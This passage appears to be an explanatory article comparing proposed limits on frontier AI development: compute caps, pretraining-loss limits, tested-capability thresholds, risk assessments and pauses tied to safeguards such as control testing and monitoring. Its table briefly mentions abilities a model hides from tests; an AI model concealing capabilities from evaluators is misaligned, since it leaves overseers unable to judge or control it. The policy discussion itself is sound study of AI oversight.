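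Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks that blocking the creation of certain models is a fundamentally bad way to slow AI down. Stein-Perlman prefers compute share caps, followed by deployment lags, because both slow research itself. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until companies had agreed on rules.

### Four things to limit

A developer could also base its limit on an assessment of the whole risk, including its safeguards, as in OpenAI's proposal for safety cases. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far:

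| Limit on | What it delays | What slips past it | How easily an outsider can check it | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large training runs or, with a share cap, most capability research | Better methods | Fairly easily for known machines, less easily for what they are doing | Loosely |
| Pretraining loss | Better pretrained models, whatever methods they use | RL and other later training | With access to the pretrained model, its training data and a shared test | Loosely |
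| Tested capability | Finished models above a set score | Abilities that the tests miss or the model hides | Fairly easily, as long as good tests exist | Fairly closely for the abilities tested |
| Assessed risk | Models without a convincing argument for their safety | Dangers that nobody thought of, and overly generous judgements | With difficulty, since it takes inside access and expert judgement | Most closely, if the assessment is sound |

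The limits that track danger best are generally the hardest to enforce. If an auditor finds that a run limited to 10²⁶ FLOP used 2 × 10²⁶, they can show a violation without arguing about what the model might do. Larsen and colleagues make the same point in favour of a limit on loss, which they consider harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

A company can also combine limits so that each covers what another misses. A cap on compute share would slow the search for methods that companies could otherwise stockpile under a loss limit, and a limit on tested capability would catch a model like o3. But each added limit means more to measure and more definitions to dispute.

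### Limits that depend on safeguards

Some critics think no number of this kind should decide whether a company may continue. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) agrees that companies should have to demonstrate control before they train a stronger model, but would test for control directly. Evaluators would give a model tasks in an isolated environment and watch whether it stays within its permissions. O’Shei writes that a loss figure "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a password that lets software use an outside service).

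Companies' own safety frameworks partly follow this logic. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks name abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to build biological weapons. The same model could then be acceptable at a company with strong safeguards but not at one with weak safeguards. A limit on compute or loss would treat the two companies alike.

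A rule about safeguards also gives a company a reason to improve them, because better safeguards let it continue sooner. Under a fixed compute cap, a company that solved its monitoring problems would have to wait as long as one that had ignored them.

Under Pachocki's proposal, a company stops when its measured capability reaches a set number and starts again once it has a required safeguard. If developers agreed on a limit of 0.70 and found a successor to today's monitoring methods before reaching it, they would not have to stop at all. If they reached the limit first, they would have to wait for the successor, even if that took three years. How much safety the limit provides therefore depends mostly on which safeguard is required, and this is also the vaguest part of the plan. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

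Someone also has to decide whether developers have reached the milestone. A company that has waited at the limit for a year, with a better model ready to train, will be tempted to accept weak evidence. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor one that OpenAI's leaders published a week later provides for outside checks.
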